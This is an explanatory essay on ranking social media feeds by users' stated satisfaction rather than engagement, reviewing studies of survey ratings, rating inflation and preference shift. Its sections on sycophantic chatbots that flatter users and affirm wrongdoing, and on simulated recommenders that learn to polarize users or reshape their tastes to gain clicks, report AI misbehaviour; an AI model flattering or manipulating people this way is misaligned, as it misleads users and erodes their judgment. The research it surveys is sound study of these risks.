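Tweets selected by what users said they wanted expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's selection, and readers' own feelings changed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because the new timeline had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The ratings reflect only whether the reader minds an insult, not how it affects the people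 insulted. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer insults aimed at Democrats, but about as many insults aimed at Republicans.

The new timeline also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement feed. So the evidence that ranking by stated preferences reduces the anger in a feed is much stronger than the evidence that it makes people less hostile to each other.

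The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they point out that twenty tweets is a very small pool and that Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might welcome polite tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

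A real platform would also have to predict most of the answers, whereas this timeline used people's actual answers. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, the feed would get roughly a fifth of the improvement in stated preference. Choosing ten tweets out of twenty is also very light optimization pressure, so the benefits might not hold when a platform chooses from a much larger pool.

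Ranking by stated preference worked better when the researchers broke ties by putting the less hostile tweet higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Ties are common with only three possible scores for twenty tweets, so a platform could improve other things considerably before having to overrule anyone's stated preference.

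### Biases that people stand by

By contrast, Milli and colleagues describe research on Facebook by Agan, Davenport and colleagues in which engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms trained on quick reactions copy people's automatic biases, and that more deliberate answers can correct them.

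The two results are compatible if people regard these biases differently. Someone may be embarrassed to learn that she scrolls past posts by people of another race, and say she wants to see them, but feel no embarrassment about avoiding the other political party. Milli and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be partly deliberate. If so, ranking posts by what users say they want should weaken the biases they would disown and preserve, or even strengthen, the others.

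### Replies and personal values on X

A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), asked 715 American users of X about their values instead of about particular posts. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). A language model labeled the values expressed in each post in two feeds, one made up of accounts the person followed and one selected by X's algorithm. The researchers then compared the values in each feed with the person's answers.

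Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) reports that users' values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with the values in posts the algorithm amplified. The algorithm tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

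The researchers attribute much of this to replies. People tended to like and repost content that matched their values, but replied more to content that clashed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but according to X's documentation, a reply could count up to 27 times as much as a like. If each reply counted as 27 likes and every other interaction as one, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight.

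Part of the negative correlation might have another explanation. If most participants cared more about helping others than about tradition, an algorithm that promoted posts about tradition to everyone would produce a negative correlation even if it ignored replies. According to Mint, Epstein stressed that the study was purely observational. It therefore can't show how much would change if X gave replies less weight.

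A survey about individual posts would probably have detected some of this mismatch, since Twitter users in 2023 said they wanted fewer political tweets like those the algorithm chose. But if likes and reposts already reflect people's values, X may be able to fix the mismatch without a survey by giving replies less weight, while still ranking entirely by engagement. X's former head of product said the weighting had changed since the study, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook made a similar change in 2021, when it stopped promoting political posts for being likely to attract comments or shares.

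A satisfaction model can easily beat an engagement formula that rewards angry replies. A fair comparison would also test it against an engagement formula with sensible weights, which neither the Twitter audit nor the X study did.

Platforms could also rank directly by people's stated values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight their feed gives each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. These results don't show that people were happier with the new feeds. Epstein told Stanford HAI that re-ranking by values could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. Something close to this happened in the simulated Twitter timeline.

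### Enjoyment and time well spent

The questions in a survey can affect whether it detects a difference between two feeds. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the items they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more. But the recommendations based on what they ideally wanted made them feel their time was better spent, and made them more willing to pay for the service and to use it again.

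A platform that asked users "Did you enjoy this?" would therefore have picked the same recommendations as one that ranked by engagement, but if it had asked "Was this worth your time?" it would probably have picked the others.

Users said they were more inclined to return, which also suggests that time well spent may matter for retention over longer periods than the single day measured in Retentive Relevance. However, users saying they are inclined to return is weaker evidence than users actually returning.

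### Facebook's political posts

Cunningham and colleagues summarize internal Facebook documents about a 15-day test in 2020, in which the company ranked political content partly by predicting whether users would call a post worth their time. Views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The survey question didn't mention accuracy, but people's answers must have been related to accuracy anyway. Perhaps many people can tell that a false or sensational story is a waste of time even when they can't resist commenting on it. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that people engaged more, on average, with posts that came close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later told the company they didn't like them.

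A 12% fall still leaves most of the misinformation in place, as one would expect if some people find false stories well worth their time. The fall could also be partly due to the feed showing less political content of every kind. And 15 days is too short for publishers to learn which posts the new ranking favors.

In a later analysis, from 2022, Facebook used surveys to evaluate a ranking change rather than as the ranking target. The company trained a model on signs of dislike, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3%, and the share of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

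### Satisfaction with the whole platform

It has been very hard to show that people become more satisfied with a platform when its feed shows them more of what they say they want. At a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, two platforms said they survey people about the product as a whole, and participants agreed that most ranking changes have effects too small to detect reliably.

Even Facebook's 2018 overhaul, which made "meaningful social interactions" the feed's main goal, had little effect on users' reported satisfaction or well-being. In one test, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. In other large samples, the effects on satisfaction with the feed were barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

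Large ranking changes have typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over six weeks, and detecting such small effects takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD at the 5% significance level, a platform needs about 6,300 answers from each of the two groups it compares. For an effect of 0.01 SD, it needs about 157,000. Only the largest platforms can run such tests, so real benefits or harms could easily go unnoticed.

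The effects may also be small because one feed is a small part of someone's life, and because a person's opinion of a company depends on many things besides how it ranks posts. A 1% rise in highly rated posts, which would be a larger gain than Google's live test achieved, may not change how anyone feels about the app.

These experiments also miss changes that affect everyone at once. If a new ranking leads creators to make different videos, people with the old ranking will see those videos too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect.

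One platform at the workshop recommended surveying users about a whole session, as a compromise between asking about a single post and asking about the company. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this choice, because someone who meant to watch four videos and watched eight may have liked every one of them, and asking about the whole session would reveal regret that asking about each video would miss.

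## What a favorable rating leaves out

A platform that surveys people about a whole session instead of one video learns something new, but it still has to rely on their answers. People can sincerely give a high rating to something that did them little good. They may answer while still in the mood the item put them in, know too little to judge it, or like it because it supported their side. Even a careful rating doesn't cover the item's effects on other people, or what the user would otherwise have done with the time. The best evidence on these gaps comes mostly from research outside the field of recommender systems.

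### When people give the rating

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, the sum of how good or bad each moment feels at the time, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole experience seems afterwards. Remembered utility depends heavily on the most intense moment and the last one, and very little on how long the experience lasted.

In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and his colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. The longer trial involved more total pain, yet 69% of people chose to repeat it.

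Something similar could happen with the viewer who waits through a long video for promised footage. Suppose that this time the footage appears, in the last of eighteen minutes. She would rate each of the first seventeen minutes 2 out of 10 and the last one 9, an average of about 2.4. If she remembers the video as the average of its best and final moments, she will rate the whole video 9. She will give a 6 to a two-minute clip that she enjoyed steadily at 6, and the platform will conclude that she prefers the long video.

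Her answer also depends on when the survey appears. Kuaishou's questionnaire, for example, can appear halfway through a video, when our viewer would have answered 2.

User value depends on considered judgment, so it differs from both experienced and remembered utility. The viewer might decide the next day that a minute of footage wasn't worth the wait, or come to value a documentary that upset her throughout. The argument for delaying a survey is that her mood would have time to fade, but she would still be answering from memory and could still overlook how long the video took.

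Researchers seem to have rarely compared people's immediate ratings of videos with their opinions days later, so the size of this gap on real feeds is largely unknown. The closest evidence is the 2023 experiment on actual and ideal preferences, in which people enjoyed one set of recommendations more but felt the other was a better use of their time.

### What people can't judge

People often can't tell how much they have learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared students' impressions of their learning with their test results in large introductory college physics courses. Some students heard a lecture from an experienced instructor, while others worked through problems on the same material in an active class. The groups swapped methods for the next topic. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had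 learned less.

Active classes take more mental effort. According to UMPI's *Did I actually learn something*, the researchers argue that students may mistake this effort for poor learning, while a smooth lecture creates an illusion of learning. ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning* mentions another of their explanations, that beginners aren't good judges of their own progress.

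Other classroom studies have had mixed results:

- In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.
- Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to an active or a conventional workshop. The active version was associated with greater knowledge and confidence, but not with higher satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire.
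- In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, medical students felt they learned more in active sessions than in lectures. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at evaluating their own learning.

If that last explanation is right, ratings are least reliable when people know least about a subject, which is often why they watch a video about it. Someone watching a video about a dietary supplement can tell whether the presenter is clear and likable, but not whether the supplement works. A satisfaction model trained on such ratings would learn to favor fluent presenters, whether or not they were right. It might also rank a smooth explanation above one that requires viewers to pause and work out the answer, even if they would learn more from the second.

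### Agreement that people rate as quality

People also give high ratings to advice that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy in AI chatbots, which they define as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. Some of it may come from training chatbots on users' approval. Across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where readers had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

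The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of them in a preprint with the same title. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were on seven-point scales when the reply was sycophantic.

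| Question | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality, but those who read them were 10 to 28% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had read sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

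People didn't seem to notice the flattery. According to Stanford (2026), participants were equally likely to call flattering and non-flattering models objective, perhaps because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked if they were wrong to spend two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

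In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. The third experiment is also harder to interpret than the other two. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, but the conflicts were real and nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, and for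 them the critical chatbot gave the worse advice.

A platform that chose between these replies by rating would still choose the sycophantic ones, even in the imagined disputes, where readers had agreed that the user was in the wrong. Feeds also offer plenty of commentary that takes the viewer's side. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences, for instance, removed many attacks on their own political side but few on the other.

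### Costs to other people

A user's favorable rating leaves out the views of other people the content affects. The girlfriend in Stanford's example had no chance to rate the chatbot's reply. Similarly, a survey of viewers excludes the friends to whom they repeat a video's false claims.

A product can harm people who don't use it when everyone around them does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this harm for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A random draw could turn a student's answer into a real offer, so students had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all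 participating students at their university, including themselves, to deactivate.

| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if other participants were also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user in this sample values the app at $55 a month by the usual measure, which compares using TikTok with being the only person who doesn't. But that user is $24 worse off than they would be on a campus without TikTok. Quitting alone would make them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. People can therefore have good reason to keep using something they would pay to get rid of for everyone.

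Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. In their sample, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to quit. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram would also have paid. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished were gone, the most common answer was fear of missing out. For comparison, they ran the same experiment with map apps and found no trap.

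These numbers are uncertain. Only 57% of people who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually unhappy with the apps. The researchers also promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%.

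The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Instagram comes out worse in this survey, although TikTok comes out worse when students put a price on each platform.

This study is about whole platforms rather than individual posts, but it describes a harm that surveys about individual posts are unlikely to detect. A student could truthfully give five stars to every video she watches and still wish that nobody on campus had the app.

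### What the user would have done instead

A rating also doesn't normally show what the user gave up. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) gives the example of someone who crosses town in heavy traffic for a highly rated restaurant and later wishes she had gone to a nearby café.

They propose two tests for a recommendation. The first is whether the user is likely to be better off going than not going. The second is how much worse the recommendation is than the best available alternative, a difference they call regret. Suppose dinner at the restaurant is worth 8 to her, minus 5 for the trip, while the café is worth 5, minus 1 for the trip. The restaurant leaves her with a net benefit of 3, so it passes the first test. But the café would have left her with 4, so her regret is 1. In a survey about the food, she will still rate the restaurant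 well above the café.

A feed mainly takes up the user's time. Asking "Is this post worth your time?" at least invites users to think about alternatives, which a star rating doesn't. But to answer well, they have to imagine how they would otherwise have spent that time. Uğurel and Yabe point out that a recommender can't observe what would have happened without its suggestion, which is why they tested their approach on simulated travelers.

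Their definition of regret may also be too demanding. It compares each recommendation with the best available option, which the user might never have found on her own. If she would otherwise have watched something worse, a mediocre video is an improvement.

### Satisfied patients

Medicine has relied on satisfaction ratings for much longer than social media has. Health plans use patient surveys to evaluate doctors and help decide their pay. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), the most satisfied patients had higher medical costs and were more likely to die. If high ratings caused or rewarded harmful care, the finding would be a serious warning for any system that optimizes for satisfaction.

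One study used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their health care and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time for them. It compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care. In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and 8.8% higher health care spending. Among the 36,428 people with mortality data, the most satisfied also had a 26% higher risk of death over an average of 3.9 years.

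Fenton and colleagues suggest this may be because patients ask for tests and treatments they don't need, and doctors who agree get better ratings. Unnecessary care can do harm. They also cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for back pain.

But the study can't show that satisfaction, or the care that produced it, caused any deaths. Seriously ill people may depend on their doctors more and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that the most satisfied patients reported better health on average. When they excluded people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, the difference in mortality grew to 44%. However, satisfied patients were more likely to describe their health as either excellent or poor, so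 the group may have included unusually many very sick people.

The most satisfied patients were also about six years older on average than the least satisfied. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so six years would raise it by around 70%. The researchers adjusted for age and many other differences to reach the reported 26%, and a small error in these adjustments could account for much of it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 53%.

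Other researchers doubted the result soon after it appeared. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, suggested several methodological reasons why patients with better experiences might also have more hospital stays, higher spending and more deaths. Brenda Sirovich, a doctor whose commentary appears in MetaFilter's *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, noted that the difference in deaths was far larger than the differences in more immediate outcomes, such as the 12% difference in hospital admissions. Extra treatment would have to be remarkably dangerous for such modest increases in care to cause those deaths.

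The study is therefore good evidence that satisfied patients don't necessarily have better outcomes, but weak evidence that satisfying them does harm. The experiments by Cheng and Deslauriers support stronger conclusions because the researchers controlled which chatbot people used or which class they took. But they studied situations in which ratings seemed likely to mislead, such as beginners learning physics or people hearing whether they were at fault in an argument. Their results can't show how often ratings mislead in an ordinary feed, where many items are recipes or football highlights that viewers can judge quite well.

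### Engagement leaves out much of the same

Defenders of satisfaction surveys can reply that engagement has most of the same gaps. If so, ratings could still be the better target, and it would be useful to compare how large each gap is under the two measures.

Engagement probably has a bigger timing problem than ratings do. People click before they have seen the video, and our viewer's long wait adds to watch time, which counts in the video's favor. Her rating has the same flaw only if the ending leaves her satisfied.

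In all three of Cheng's experiments, sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning more than it raised their ratings of quality. A platform that ranked by expected return visits might therefore favor flattery even more than one that ranked by quality ratings. This is only suggestive, because participants said what they intended to do and the researchers didn't observe whether they came back.

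Ratings may sometimes be a worse guide than behavior to how much people learn. In the physics courses, counting how often students answered questions or worked on problems would have favored the active classes, where they learned more. But in a feed, a video that demands effort is likely to lose viewers quickly, so ranking by watch time would probably penalize it too.

Neither ratings of individual posts nor engagement reflects the costs that Bursztyn and colleagues measured. Students used TikTok and Instagram often, so they would have seemed satisfied to a platform that looked only at their behavior. The researchers asked a different question and found that many of the students wanted the apps gone.

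## How raters and creators change once ratings decide what is shown

The gaps between ratings and value described so far would exist even if people's rating habits and creators' videos stayed the same. But both change, and once a platform ranks by ratings, its ranking causes some of that change.

If a viewer gives a cooking channel five stars in September and four in October, the platform can't tell from the ratings alone why the score fell. She may be rating more strictly, giving four stars to videos she enjoys just as much as before. Her expectations may have risen, so that a video as good as last month's no longer impresses her. Or her preferences may have changed, perhaps because her feed has filled up with travel videos and she now cares less about cooking.

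A satisfaction model trained on September's answers will make different mistakes depending on why a viewer's answers have since changed. If she now grades everything one star lower, the predictions are too high but still rank the videos correctly. If her expectations have risen, the predictions are too high for channels she knows well, but not for new ones. If her preferences have changed, the predictions are wrong for whole subjects. Retraining on October's answers makes the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't show why they went wrong or whether the feed was responsible.

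### More stars for the same work

Ratings can rise for years mainly because people have lowered their standards. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied an online labor market where employers hire people for remote work and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals.

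Ratings may have risen because workers got better. To separate real improvement from inflation, the researchers used the written comments that came with the ratings, which employers had less reason to inflate. They trained a model to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over the period they compared, but the model predicted an average of only 4.25 from the later comments. Improvement therefore explains 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and inflation explains the rest, about 68%.

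Comparing the ratings given with identical comments leads to a similar result without a model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The exact share of the rise due to inflation is uncertain. If comments became inflated too, 68% is too low. But *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study by Filippas, Horton and Golden, put the share at 35–45% or more. In the abstract of the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues attribute "much of" the rise to inflation without giving a number.

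The marketplace also asked employers for private feedback that it promised not to show to anyone else on the site. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public.

In March 2015 the marketplace began publishing each worker's average private score. It updated the average only after five new scores, so workers generally couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Private scores started to rise immediately, while the tone of the comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation for an anonymous score, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many gave higher scores because they didn't want to harm the worker's prospects. They acknowledge that scores may also have risen because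 workers started telling employers how much the private score mattered.

They argue that this reluctance feeds on itself. As the average rises, four stars turns from a decent score into a damaging one, and considerate employers switch to five. Their formal model supports only part of this argument. In the model, an employer who has had a bad experience gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × Δw

where b is the benefit of being honest, Δw is the pay a worker loses through a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels. Ratings in the model are either good or bad, and a good rating means less as more employers lie, so Δw shrinks. Suppose half of all workers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%, and a successful job is worth 1. A bad rating then costs a worker 0.36 when every employer is honest, but only about 0.18 when almost none are. The model can explain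 why ratings rise and then level off, but not why a four would come to hurt more than it used to.

Survey answers about videos should inflate less than ratings of workers, because they are private and no single answer visibly hurts anyone. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when people rate products or films, and they note that these scores are lower and more spread out, and have sometimes fallen over time. But employers became more generous even with anonymous scores once those scores affected someone's livelihood. Viewers might do the same if they learn that their answers determine whether a small creator finds an audience. They would probably be kinder to a person they like than to a large company, in which case inflation would change the order of the feed as well as the average score.

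Inflation also weakens any fixed cutoff, such as Google's reward threshold, because more items pass it each year. Raising the cutoff helps only while ratings still differ. Once most items have five stars, their ratings no longer distinguish them.

### Getting used to good videos

Rising expectations can lower ratings even when quality stays the same. In this example with invented numbers, a viewer's rating of a channel is its quality minus the quality she expected. After each video, her expectation moves halfway toward the quality she just saw. She starts with an expectation of 5.

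| Video | Steady channel: quality | Steady channel: rating | Uneven channel: quality | Uneven channel: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.63 | 0 | −6.88 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.31 | 10 | 6.56 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.16 | 0 | −6.72 |

The steady channel's ratings fade toward zero although every video is as good as the first, and they will never total more than 10, however many videos it releases. A satisfaction model trained on the first video would predict a rating of 5 for each one. After retraining on the second, it would rank the channel below a newcomer with a quality of 8, because a viewer who expected a quality of 5 would give the newcomer a 3.

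The uneven channel alternates between excellent and worthless videos. If the platform counts negative ratings in full, they cancel out the positive ones, and the channel gains nothing in the long run. If the platform counts negative ratings as zero, the channel eventually earns about 6.7 points on every second video. Over ten videos it collects about 31 points, compared with 10 for the steady channel, while giving the viewer half the total quality. A creator who noticed this would hold back good material to keep expectations low.

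Real systems can come close to counting negative ratings as zero, either because they use a cutoff like Google's or because people who swipe away from a bad video never get a survey.

The example is exaggerated, since people surely judge a video partly by how good it is, not only by comparison with the last one. Falling ratings can have other causes. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of Amazon in which the people who valued a product most bought it first, which can lower later ratings even if no one's expectations change.

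### Making users easier to please

A recommender trained to maximize only the rating of the next video has to find one that suits the viewer's current tastes. One trained to maximize ratings over the coming months can also change her tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy, either because there is more content for them or because people with strong tastes respond more reliably. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training makes the system repeat early recommendations that lead to better ratings later.

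Platforms optimize for later outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie et al. (2019) tested a system on YouTube's home page that chose videos for their expected long-term engagement. They report significantly higher engagement than with recommendations chosen for the immediate response.

Designers can try to avoid the problem by training the system only on immediate results, but this may not be enough. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they later receive. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better, or by changing its audience until people are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues note that the same problem can arise with any system trained on human feedback.

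In their simulated news service, showing an article always made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. The researchers trained some recommenders to predict only the next click. They trained others the same way but regularly replaced the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate. The copying improved accuracy, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and so did the mix of readers who visited. No recommender was planning ahead, but one that happened to make its audience more predictable was more likely to be copied.

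Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one with the best results. Even if every version ranks by the next predicted rating, the company may pick the one whose effects on its users most improved its results. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving recommenders between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two simple tests but not in the news service.

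Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give a more explicit example in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as making a recommendation that the system would not have made if its choices had no effect on what users want. Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and received a reward for every click. They assumed that seeing articles from the other side makes people more partisan, as some studies of social media have found.

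A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the articles to identify which side the user was on. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked but which made the user more partisan. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them what they liked.

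Rough arithmetic shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.1 clicks. If those seven articles raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40% to 60%, the last fifteen articles get three extra clicks, for a net gain of about 0.9. Ratings could create the same incentive, since a more partisan viewer may also give more stars to partisan videos.

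The recommender gained surprisingly little by polarizing people. A crude alternative, which picked sources at random for ten articles and then stuck with the one that had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet when the researchers retrained their system several times, it kept learning to polarize people. A platform therefore can't assume that tampering will appear only when it greatly increases the reward.

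### Measuring the change

To avoid harmful preference shifts, a platform first has to detect them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change its users before launch. Their method learns from past choices how people's preferences develop, then simulates the same people using the new system.

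They then judge the recommended items by three standards: the preferences users end up with, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed from a feed of random items. The random feed stands in for how people might have changed without a recommender. The table shows the total value of the recommendations to simulated users by each standard.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
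|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, adjusted to count all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best if the platform considers only what users currently want, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the users' original preferences. A satisfaction survey would not detect this, because people answer with the preferences they have now.

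When the researchers rewarded the long-term recommender for doing well by all three standards, its users changed much less. They describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but value measured by users' current preferences fell by 30%, which few companies would consider a small loss.

They also designed the simulation so that a long-term system would benefit from changing people, and they don't claim that every real platform works this way. A random feed isn't an ideal standard either. If good recommendations lead someone to a lifelong love of jazz, her tastes have also moved away from where random videos would have taken them, and the method would penalize the system for that.

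### Which version of a person counts

Even a platform that could predict every preference shift would have to decide which ones are acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The original Bob would want the system never to show them, even if he came to like them, and the changed Bob would want it to always show them, so no way of choosing content is best by both standards.

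A system that scores each recommendation by what Bob wants at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy theory it recommends scores −100 because he hates it, but each later one scores 100, so the later scores soon outweigh the first. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

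The researchers compared eight possible objectives, including these two. Each either could lead to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also note that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome. If Bob had hated exercise and come to love it, his numbers might be the same. So a platform can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change was good for him.

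Defining user value as informed and considered judgment gives us a reason to distrust the changed Bob if he has false beliefs. But it doesn't settle cases where both versions of a person are well informed and want different things.

A platform's retraining schedule determines whether its satisfaction model reflects users' current or past preferences, even if no one has considered that choice. A model retrained every month scores videos by what users want now, while one that is never retrained scores them by what users wanted when they answered the survey. Platforms retrain because old predictions become inaccurate, but retraining can hide how the feed itself has changed what users want.

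Suppose a viewer likes cooking and travel videos equally, but the model slightly overestimates how much she likes travel. Her feed shows more travel, and if seeing more of it makes her like it more, as in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, her next answers will favor travel. The model retrains on those answers and shows her still more. Its original overestimate has now become accurate, so the model will do well on every accuracy check, and her ratings may even have gone up. A recommender doesn't have to plan ahead for this to happen. The short-sighted recommender in the 2022 simulations also pulled users in one direction, though less strongly.

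### Evidence from real feeds

The four studies of preference shift rely on simulations or hypothetical examples, and the simulations assume that recommendations change people. The studies show what a system could learn to do if users respond that way, but not how often it happens. In 2022, Carroll and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

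Field experiments since then have had mixed results. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) contrasts two of them. Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions, compared with a chronological feed.

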